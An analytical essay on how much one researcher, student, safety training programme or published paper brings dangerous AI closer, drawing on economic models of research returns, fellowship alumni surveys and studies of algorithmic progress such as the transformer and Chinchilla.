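A person who takes a research job makes the field move slightly faster for as long as she works there. Economists commonly treat the speed of research as proportional to *L* raised to the power *λ* (lambda), where *L* is the number of researchers. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number raises the speed by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results.

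Adding one researcher to a field of *N* multiplies the speed of progress by (1 + 1/*N*)^*λ*, which is almost exactly 1 + *λ*/*N*. If the field would otherwise need *T* years to reach the dangerous level, the extra researcher shortens that time by about *Tλ*/*N* years. With 10,000 researchers, a *λ* of 0.5 and five years to go, that is 0.00025 years, or a little over two hours. Someone who works in the field for only one of the five years shortens it by about 26 minutes.

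These inputs are for illustration only, and *λ* is by far the hardest to measure, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of *λ* to a second quantity, *β* (beta), which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses figures in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level) have both roughly tripled each year. That makes the ratio 1, but *λ* and *β* could both be 1, or both be 0.5, for example. Extra people add more in the first case, but ideas also run out faster.

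Most published estimates are therefore of the ratio, which economists call the returns to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several for software, with central values from about 0.8 for computer chess to 1.9 for language models. He says his data can't identify *λ* separately and assumes only that it is no more than 1. Other work assumes a specific value for *λ*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a *β* of 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, which assumes no duplication of effort and so a *λ* of 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a *λ* of 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in the next, without measuring either.

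Among these works, the only separate estimates for AI research come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, published with Epoch AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's central values for three subfields and gets a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Taken literally, a *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting paper authors, and computing power was growing quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra chips.

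Spending can also be used to estimate *λ*. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, a company that spends well adjusts its budget until the last dollar spent on researchers achieves as much as the last dollar spent on chips. At that point, a 1% increase in researchers raises research output by 1% multiplied by researchers' share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If speed rises in proportion to total research effort, *λ* for people alone is then about one third.

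| *λ* | Where it comes from | Time saved by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Lower value in *GATE* | 0.6 hours |
| 0.33 | Salary share cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 1.5 hours |
| 0.4 | Higher value in *GATE* | 1.8 hours |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 2.2 hours |
| 1 | Upper limit assumed by Tadepalli | 4.4 hours |
| 1.40 | Average calculated by Chan and colleagues | 6.1 hours |

The table assumes 10,000 researchers and five years throughout, so only *λ* changes the last column. The estimate varies tenfold, but stays between about half an hour and a working day. *β* affects it only through the number of years left. If ideas are harder to find, progress takes longer, but one more person still shortens that time by the same fraction.

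The other assumptions can matter as much. If the number of researchers doubled every year, which it couldn't do for long, the two hours would shrink to about 11 minutes, because the newcomer would soon be a much smaller part of the workforce and the field would be moving much faster by the end. The effect also depends on whom the employer would otherwise have hired. If that person is 95% as productive and leaves AI research for good after being rejected, the newcomer's counterfactual effect is a twentieth of two hours, or six minutes. If the rejected candidate takes a similar job at a rival company, the field still gains almost a whole researcher.

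Some people contribute far more than one unit of *L*. Tadepalli objects to the standard model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same formula, a researcher who contributes as much as a hundred ordinary ones saves about nine days. Even that may underestimate the effect of a rare idea, which should be estimated with the calculation for a single gain.

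Small contributions also add up quickly under the formula, which was another of Conjecture's concerns. A thousand extra people in a field of 10,000 together save about 85 days over five years, or about two hours each.

### People and chips

Adding researchers speeds up progress only if they have the computing power to test their ideas, which they do by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If every experiment is already waiting for chips, another researcher mostly makes the queue longer, and *λ* for people is close to zero. But *λ* is much higher if clever researchers can get the same information from smaller experiments.

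Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how AI companies changed their mix of people and computing power as prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how many people and how much computing power each team gets, then compare the teams' progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both.

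A shortage of chips can also limit how much a discovery speeds up progress. Some methods help large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computing power. Further improvements then add nothing until more chips arrive. A discovery made at that limit would save no time by itself, although it might save some later.

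### When AI does part of the research

These estimates count only human researchers, and the companies' own figures suggest that this is becoming a poor method. Anthropic reports that AI was writing over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. It also reports that in August AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% in early 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

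These numbers measure activity more than progress. Code is only one part of research, and a company can produce much more code without discovering much more. Chan and colleagues note that success on tests doesn't always make people more productive in real work, and that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced humans could complete in hours or days. OpenAI also didn't give the starting size of the share that increased a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research, compared with salaries and experiments. That is one of the numbers an outsider would need to replace *L* with something better.

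They still made a rough estimate of what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, which raises the score by 0.065 points. To keep progress accelerating, each further point must therefore increase research productivity by at least about 15% (1% ÷ 0.065).

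To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues started from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, so a fourfold increase is about 9% a point. They think the engineers very probably overestimated. The same arithmetic gives only 2–4% a point for a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are averages over the whole period. Newer models have probably added more for each point than older ones, so the average could be well below the threshold while the latest models are close to it.

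The estimate depends on whether the loop sustains itself, because that determines which of the earlier equations is more accurate. Chan and colleagues consider a case where AI does all the research and computing power never becomes a limit. Using the *λ* and *β* from the table's last row, they find that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, and that progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. With their numbers, the time-saved formula gives about two days as the time by which a 1% gain at the start brings later levels forward, and about five hours for the same gain a year and a half later.

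The evidence that progress would go this way is weak. In two of the three subfields behind the average, the uncertainty range for the returns to research includes values below 1, at which progress slows down. In Tadepalli's model, which doesn't assume that AI does all the research, the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research each chip yields on those tasks must both improve fast enough. Both did in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

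Progress might also speed up in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, while improving more slowly at messier work. Someone estimating the effect of an act would then need to know which kind of ability makes AI dangerous, because the act could speed up one kind and barely affect the other.

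The most direct consequence for an individual researcher is that *N* may become enormous. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier company's computing power could do the work of at least two million top researchers. Adding one equally able human would then save about 40 seconds over five years, compared with two hours when the same person was one of 10,000. Money, however, would buy research labour directly, because more chips could run more AI researchers.

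But that assumes AI can take over every task. In Tadepalli's model, if some tasks still need people, those tasks eventually limit the rest, and total research output becomes proportional to the number of humans available for them. One more person among 10,000 would again make a difference of about one part in 10,000. That person would still save less time than before if AI had made everything else faster. With one year left to the dangerous level instead of five, the same researcher would save about 26 minutes, though on Christiano's view each of those minutes would be more useful to people working on safety.

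## Does learning deep learning speed up AI if nothing is published?

A student who works through a deep learning textbook adds nothing to what the field knows, so any effect on timelines has to come from what the student does next. The question of whether study is therefore harmless came up in the comments on *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, an essay Rob Bensinger wrote from notes by Nate Soares. The essay asks researchers to stop work that might bring AGI closer or, if they won't stop, to publish none of it. A commenter, 307th, replied that the people most likely to comply were beginners, who had the most to gain from working on capabilities for a while, even if they never published the results.

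Another commenter thought that acquiring skills isn't capabilities work, and that 307th had therefore misread the request. This commenter had spent six months studying reinforcement learning and transformers (the network design behind most language models) without improving anything "beyond the level that humanity was capable of before", let alone publishing an improvement.

307th answered that real learning requires more than reading, and that a student should try to beat the best results on Atari games, the old video games researchers use to test reinforcement learning. While studying, 307th kept having ideas that seemed likely to improve on existing methods. When 307th tested them, they usually failed, turned out to be old, or proved more complicated than they had looked. A student too frightened to run such tests would understand AI less without delaying its progress at all, and would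 worry more, because untested ideas all look as if they might work.

A third participant agreed that people should test their ideas, but said there is plenty to do between reading old papers and trying to beat them. A learner can reproduce known results and check how well they hold up when conditions change. If a learner stumbles on something important, it can go "into your filing cabinet" instead of being published.

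All three thought people should study. They disagreed about how close to the frontier a learner should aim, and the answer depends on when other people get something new from the learner's work.

### When something new reaches other people

Reading about deep learning teaches only the reader. Reproducing a known result also adds nothing to what the field knows, although the learner ends up with working code and a much better idea of why the method works. Posting the code online might save someone else a week of work, but they could already have found the method in the original paper.

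Private experiments can reveal something nobody else knows. According to the commenter who suggested the filing cabinet, this is unlikely for most beginners, and 307th's record of failed and second-hand ideas is fairly typical. Beginners also have few chips. Another commenter suggested counting "research points" instead of hours, because an hour from a strong researcher at a rich company, with good tools and plenty of compute, achieves far more than an hour from a student without them.

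If a private experiment does work, the discovery reaches other people only if the learner lets it out, but that is easier to do than it sounds. Bensinger and Soares warn that information leaks over time, so unpublished capabilities work still shortens timelines, though potentially by much less than published work. They also ask people not to announce that something can be done, even if they keep the method secret, since a rival who knows that a problem has a solution will search for it with more confidence. Keeping a discovery private also doesn't help much if the learner later joins a frontier developer and remembers it.

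Research that a person must publish is different because it requires sharing something new with others. For most students, this requirement begins with a doctorate.

### Does a doctorate touch the frontier?

307th saw someone online hesitate over a doctorate in machine learning because it might require capabilities research. Another person advised the student to make sure any such research was unimportant. 307th thought this was terrible advice, because students who hold back from thinking hard about AI for years will learn much less, at the age when they have the most to learn and the least power to change timelines. 307th wrote that the date of AGI would move by a small but real amount if OpenAI left the race, but by "about zero" if one bright doctoral candidate did.

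The filing-cabinet commenter objected to that reasoning, arguing that most individuals have almost no effect on anything large, including solving alignment, so a tiny effect can't settle the matter. The commenter thought a student should compare the expected results of different doctorates and of not doing one. The commenter also denied that avoiding the most sensitive topics means thinking less deeply, and advised students who must publish not to seek out work on the critical path to AGI.

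The commenter thought that most doctoral students in machine learning don't have this problem in practice, since their research won't matter after a few more improvements in general-purpose models. Before the GPT models, for example, many researchers in language processing tuned small networks for one narrow task each. General models later did those tasks without the special tuning. The commenter was willing to bet that much of the previous five years' work on understanding video would become obsolete in the same way.

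This is a plausible account of what happened to many theses, but it rests on two examples and a guess. Testing it would require tracing which published methods frontier developers use and how many of those came from doctoral students. Even if the account is right about most theses, the exceptions could account for nearly all of the effect. For example, Alex Krizhevsky was a graduate student in Toronto in 2012 when he built the image-recognition network that helped set off the deep learning boom.

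If nine theses in ten contribute nothing to the frontier and the tenth student contributes as much as an ordinary frontier researcher, the average doctoral student brings dangerous AI forward by about 13 minutes. This uses the earlier estimate that an ordinary researcher in a field of 10,000 brings it forward by a little over two hours. The average would be much higher if even one student in a few thousand had as much influence as Krizhevsky. But students usually have some idea whether a project is a special-purpose tool for reading X-rays or a cheaper way to train large language models, and they can choose between them.

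### A learner can take a job

The main objection to the separating view is that a learner who publishes nothing can still help a frontier developer by going to work there. Studying deep learning and working for a developer use the same skills. One rough test for research engineers, given in a DeepMind job notice, was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Learners who follow the cautious advice to reproduce known results are also practising for that test.

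Training programmes for safety researchers also make people employable, as intended. In a 2024 survey, MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, asked alumni who had got past a first interview how the programme had helped. Of these, 49% cited better research or technical skills and 38% cited credentials that employers could recognise. Skills and a stronger CV were again the most common benefits reported in a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025.

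Teachers and organisers multiply the effect. Asya Bergal, who funds AI safety programmes at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that these programmes reliably change careers. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team funded among the four main influences on their career, and a quarter named a university group. Bergal warns that her team found many of the respondents through the programmes. The survey also included only people in or near the field she wanted them to enter, so it can't show how many others the programmes sent elsewhere.

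One of her examples is Neel Nanda, who was fairly sure he would go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Contact with safety researchers and a year of internships led him to Anthropic instead. He is now at Google DeepMind, where he studies how to understand what goes on inside models. This counts as safety research, but someone with slightly different interests could have followed the same path into building models.

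The history of the frontier companies is an even bigger problem for the view that training is harmless. In a forum discussion of this kind of work, one participant wrote that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of efforts to get people working on the dangers of AI, and that if those companies count, such efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far. Others replied that anyone who counts the companies must also credit the same efforts with the whole movement concerned about AI risk. They added that new programmes can't accelerate AI nearly as much as the early ones did, because so much other money and talent is now in the field.

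Studying deep learning may also make people more willing to work on AI. A commenter under 307th's essay claimed that people with a deep knowledge of deep learning and neuroscience are mostly less worried about doom, and gave a personal estimate of about 5%. Another commenter doubted the pattern, and the first admitted that selection could explain part of it, since worried people tend to stay out of the field. If study does reduce worry, some learners will accept jobs they would once have refused. The effect on timelines is the same whether they have lost their scruples or learned that the danger is smaller than they had thought.

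Courses designed for people worried about AI seem to steer them toward safety work instead. ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering for safety research, asked participants in its eighth course how confident they were that technical safety work was the right career for them. The average rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

### Where trainees went

The best-documented group is the first four MATS cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. In early to mid 2024, MATS heard back from 72 of them (46%). Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on capabilities.

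That last figure represents one person. MATS originally published 7%, then removed two people who hadn't finished the programme in time and two who had answered the survey late. Including the two late answers would make the figure 4.1%, or three people in 74, though MATS considers that misleading because other late answers were left out. Two of the three said they worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so this is frontier work. The third helped start companies meant to improve safety.

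The true share may be higher than 1.4%, because more than half of the alumni didn't answer the survey, and those who went to work on capabilities might be less keen to answer one from a safety programme. When someone quoted the 1.4% in a later forum discussion, a person from MATS replied that the programme's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role. MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni, from a total of 446 fellows, work directly in AI safety or security. If the eight-to-one ratio applies to the same people, about 10% work on capabilities.

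In the summer of 2025, Christopher Clay looked at a wider group, collecting 647 profiles of people who had taken part in any of nine AI safety and governance fellowships. He found in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that around 80% were still in the field. When asked about frontier developers, he estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at one outside its safety teams, though some of them may have had jobs in law or communications. His sample included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he says he was "eyeballing it a bit" when he decided who worked in safety.

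Short courses publish less about what their participants do afterwards. When ARENA's autumn 2024 course ended, four of its 33 participants had full-time safety jobs and 24 were applying for one or planning to. Six people had confirmed safety jobs at the end of the eighth ARENA course, but all six had their offers before it began, so the teaching can't have led to them. ML4Good's founder writes in *Best practices already exist* that about 150 of that programme's roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, which leaves about 250 unaccounted for.

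People who work in safety can still affect capabilities. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026) that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people want to use an AI more once they can steer it. But that effect comes from the research these people go on to do, not from the learning itself.

The people in these samples chose courses about preventing harm from AI, so we can learn little from them about ordinary students. Knowing how many people with AI doctorates enter industry wouldn't help much either, because industry includes fraud detection at a bank as well as training models at OpenAI. For everyone who has learned deep learning, we can estimate a rough upper limit on the share who work in frontier research. If a million people have learned it and there are 10,000 frontier research jobs, at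 most 1% of them can hold one at any time.

### An estimate for one learner

If 5% of learners join frontier work, close to Clay's figure, and each of those who do saves a little over two hours, the expected effect is about seven minutes per learner. All of that effect comes from the 5% taking frontier jobs.

The estimate falls to just under two minutes with the 1.4% from the MATS survey, and rises to 13 minutes with 10%. Changing the assumed value of one more researcher has about as large an effect. At 5%, the earlier range of about half an hour to six hours gives an estimate between two and 18 minutes.

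These figures count every recruit as someone who would not have done frontier work without the training. That is too pessimistic for most courses. One MATS alumnus said they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous machine learning job. Such people could have moved to a frontier developer without further training. If 4% of a course's students would have done frontier work anyway and 5% do so afterwards, the course accounts for only one percentage point, which brings dangerous AI forward by a little over a minute per student. If 7% would have done so and the course lowers that to 5% by persuading some of them to work on safety instead, it delays dangerous AI by nearly three minutes per student.

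The number falls further because the employer could have hired someone else. If each recruit displaced a nearly equal candidate who then left the field, as in the earlier example, the seven minutes would shrink to 20 seconds. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS program, so there is no shortage of people who want training.

Allowing for rare talent raises the estimate. If one learner in a thousand contributes as much as a hundred ordinary researchers and saves nine days, that adds about 13 minutes to the average, nearly twice as much as all the ordinary recruits add. Nobody knows with any confidence how common such people are or how many of them would have reached the frontier anyway, so the seven-minute estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Even at ten times the size, it would be far less than the effect of the job.

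Teaching can have a larger effect than studying because the minutes add up across students. If a course has 1,000 students and 5% of them join frontier work because of it, dangerous AI arrives about four and a half days sooner. If the students would otherwise have taken an equally good course elsewhere, the teacher has almost no effect.

Defenders of safety programmes say that even a high rate of leakage can be worth it because so few people work on safety. One of them imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, with MATS adding 500 to each group, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But the extra 500 capabilities researchers also bring the deadline closer, so the better ratio alone doesn't show that the world is safer. Under the same assumptions as before, they would shorten five years by about 44 days. If extra people speed up safety research as much as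 they speed up capabilities research, the larger safety field would still do about 20% more work in the time left. This favours the programme, provided that the new safety researchers are about as good as the existing ones and their work doesn't itself speed up capabilities.

### Who answers for the later choice?

A learner might reply that the seven minutes have nothing to do with learning, since she can finish the course and then turn down an offer from a frontier developer. When the offer comes, she will also know far more than she does now about the company, the team and who else might take the job. If she has decided to refuse and will keep to that decision, her studying has no effect through employment.

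People don't always predict their own choices well. By the end of a course, the learner may have new friends at the company, a large salary offer and less fear of AI. Philosophers disagree about how to treat a choice like this. Possibilists say that a person should begin the best course of action open to her, since she is free to complete it. On this view, the learner may ignore the chance that she gives in. Actualists say that she should take account of what she will in fact do later, even if she could do better. She should then look at what happened to people who began with the same intentions, and 5% would be a reasonable starting estimate.

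The actualists have the better method for estimating effects, since timelines depend on what people do, not what they could have done. But the estimate for learning should count only how much it changes the chance that she does frontier work. When she later decides whether to take the job, she should count the full two hours, minus whatever a replacement would have contributed.

Both calculations are legitimate because they inform separate decisions, but adding them together would count the same damage twice if the learner takes the job. It would also be wrong to treat studying and taking the job as similar risks because one sometimes leads to the other. If studying has a 5% chance of leading to the job, it has a twentieth of the job's expected effect, and the learner can still reduce that to zero by refusing the job. She can make refusal more likely by setting limits before she starts studying,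 as Matuschak did for his own projects.

A teacher can't turn down jobs on her students' behalf, but she can choose what to teach and which jobs to recommend. One participant in the discussion of safety programmes suggested judging them by where they send people. In this view, good programmes put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening with AI, while bad ones mostly send them to places that reward building more powerful systems.

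## Which publications speed up AI, and by how much?

A published method can help everyone who trains models, while a student's notes on deep learning help one person, but most papers never improve the best AI systems. A published result brings dangerous AI closer only if it is new, works in models far larger than those it was tested on, and isn't something others were about to find anyway. Someone with enough computing power to use it must also notice it and try it.

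A result has to meet all of these conditions, so the chances multiply. Suppose one new result in ten works at scale, developers adopt one in ten of those, and one in ten of the adopted results would otherwise have stayed undiscovered for years. Then one new result in a thousand has a lasting effect. I made up these odds, but if the real ones are similar, the average effect of a paper depends almost entirely on a few papers.

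### Where the gains came from

Researchers usually measure a training method by the computing power it saves. If a model trained with a new method performs as well as one trained with the old method and twice the computing power, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from all the methods that came into use over about a decade. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which a model makes smaller errors as it gets bigger and trains on more text:

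error = *a*/*S*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*

Here *S* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, *D* is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers represented better methods by multiplying *S* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the year of release, so that a newer model performs like a larger old one. The best fit implied that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training became about 22,000 times as efficient over nine years. The computing power developers used grew even more, about a millionfold, and the researchers attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to this growth.

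An equation like this can't show which discoveries mattered. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment to identify them. The researchers took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same score. Most swaps increased the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the transformer design itself, increased it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. Improvements overlap, so a method that saves 20% in its original tests may save much less in a system that already uses several others.

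That left nearly all of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team compared transformers of several sizes with the design they replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer compares the words in a passage with one another directly, so chips can process the whole passage at once during training. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Its gain therefore depends on the amount of computing power used. If the old method uses computing power *C*, the new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match it, where *f*(*C*) is the gain.

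If that trend continued up to the computing budgets of 2023, the transformer was worth a factor of 352 by then. Another factor of 3.7 came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of their extra computing power on bigger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted was worth a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the Chinchilla correction for 16% and the rest for 12%.

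These percentages are less certain than they look. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than any commercial model has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by a co-author of the 2024 estimate, gives the result considerable weight but objects that it means "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Cunningham and colleagues are more confident and treat it as established that past gains came mostly at large scales. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't run experiments on training data, which may have improved more than the models.

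Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) supports the claim in its title by comparing the training data of two models. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. The later Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions, all chosen to make it good at the skills people test.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to measure the difference. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using combinations of the two and gave them ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At their largest computing budget, the newest data was worth a factor of 12 and the newest recipe a factor of 3.7.

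On that evidence, someone who releases a well-filtered collection of text could do more for AI progress than someone who publishes a new network design. But Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well. Frontier developers also spend billions on data they don't share, so a public collection may help their smaller competitors most.

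### A few large results or many small ones?

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 study in which Katja Grace looked at several decades of progress in chess programs, physics simulations and other software. She found that improvements "tend to be incremental" and form a fairly smooth curve over time.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes explains how one discovery can look like steady progress. Suppose developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then change only the size of their models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with size, the usual statistics will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, although nobody has improved one. Byrnes, who says he is not an expert on the subject, guesses that changes to the core methods other than the transformer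 have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018.

He checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. He guessed these factors to fit the total, but they are consistent with the idea that one or two designs and a lot of work on data produced most of the gain.

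Measuring efficiency also misses some of what researchers contribute. Patel and Han point out that very large training runs used to break down or run out of memory, and that much research on models went into preventing this. A paper on how to keep training stable may show almost no gain in a small test and still make a much larger model possible. Many such modest results could add up, so the field probably depends less on a few papers than the 72% figure suggests.

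Important results are also hard to recognise early. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a researcher with only a few chips might have tested the transformer and seen no advantage. This partly supports the lumping view's claim that nobody can tell in advance which contributions will matter. But it also means that a paper from a small laboratory usually does not advance the frontier until a rich developer pays to test the idea on a large model.

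### How much time one paper can save

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer improved performance as much as using 7.2 times the computing power would have, with a range of 3 to 46. They call this nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The field was also buying more chips, so without the transformer it would have caught up sooner than that. If efficiency doubles every 8.4 months and computing budgets double every six, their combined effect doubles about every three and a half months, and a 7.2-fold gain equals about ten months of progress.

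The figures from Gundlach and colleagues give a longer time, because the transformer's advantage kept growing. In their figures, computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year and efficiency grows 2.1-fold, or 8.6-fold combined. At that rate, a 352-fold gain takes about 2.7 years.

Both times are upper limits, since they assume that nobody else would have found the transformer or anything as good.

Most useful papers offer far less than the transformer did. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. If an outsider published a 1.2-fold improvement that worked at scale and every leading developer adopted it, the field would gain about four weeks. But the companies find many such improvements themselves, so they would probably have found this one too. If there is a 1% chance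 that nobody else would have found it before AI became dangerous, the expected saving is about seven hours. That is more than the roughly two hours an ordinary frontier researcher saves in five years of work, but it applies only to a paper whose improvement works at scale and is adopted by every leading developer.

### Would someone else have found it?

In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. He thought many discoveries credited to one person only look like exceptions, because rivals who were close to the same result dropped their work once someone else published. In AI, several researchers between the 1970s and the mid-1980s independently worked out backpropagation, the method that shows how to adjust each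 number in a neural network.

If Merton was right, someone else would eventually have made most discoveries. But AI timelines depend on how long that would have taken, which can't be inferred from his argument. Several people invented backpropagation, yet it took more than a decade to become popular.

Two discoveries about language models suggest that useful ideas can take very different amounts of time to become widely known. Byrnes thinks the mistake that the Chinchilla team corrected made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers found it fairly soon after that. Companies were spending so much on training that they had a strong reason to look. Chain-of-thought prompting spread much more slowly. According to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, it was known for a few years only to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran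 on OpenAI's models. Wider publicity then led developers to train models to reason this way.

If the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had never been written, someone else would probably have developed the transformer soon afterward. Translation systems had used its central mechanism, attention, since 2014. A month before the paper appeared, researchers at Facebook published a translation system with a different design that also didn't process words one at a time. A delay of a year or two therefore seems more likely than one of ten, though this can't be tested.

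### What frontier developers still publish

Google's researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Google DeepMind now holds back papers it considers strategic for six months, according to a 2025 Financial Times report described in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind responded that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting tides*.

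Wider counts also show a decline. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers at five AI conferences with an author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry's share of funding for conference papers fell after 2020, but warns that companies may be publishing elsewhere. Neither count separates frontier developers from other companies. Stanford's 2026 AI Index finds that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, with little information released about their training (News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026)).

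Companies sometimes still publish sensitive information on purpose. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on the company's pretraining progress along with a call for limits across the industry, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Such figures can help outsiders judge how fast AI is progressing without explaining how to build it. They may also encourage rivals, as Bensinger and Soares feared.

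Secrecy makes it harder to estimate how much an outsider's research speeds up AI. A frontier company may already be using a result that is new to the public. Publishing the result doesn't help that company, but it helps its competitors catch up, and a closer race may push all of them to hurry. DeepMind's embargo is evidence that the company expects some papers to help its competitors. The embargo's length also suggests that a lead of a few months is worth protecting.

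### When safety research improves capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the safety method that people most often blame for speeding up AI. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. To change this, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model to predict their choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT.

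Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, thinks it had little effect on AI timelines. In a post that Conjecture's researchers quote, he says that imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers written by people, works nearly as well. He also says that as models improved, it became increasingly certain that someone would have developed RLHF. He expects safety research to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and each extra person adds less when many are already working on a problem. He allows that the details of a particular case could change this conclusion.

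Conjecture's researchers replied that markets can miss obvious ideas, but conceded that "something as low hanging as RLHF" might have come eventually. Their worries about compounding and small contributions adding up also apply here.

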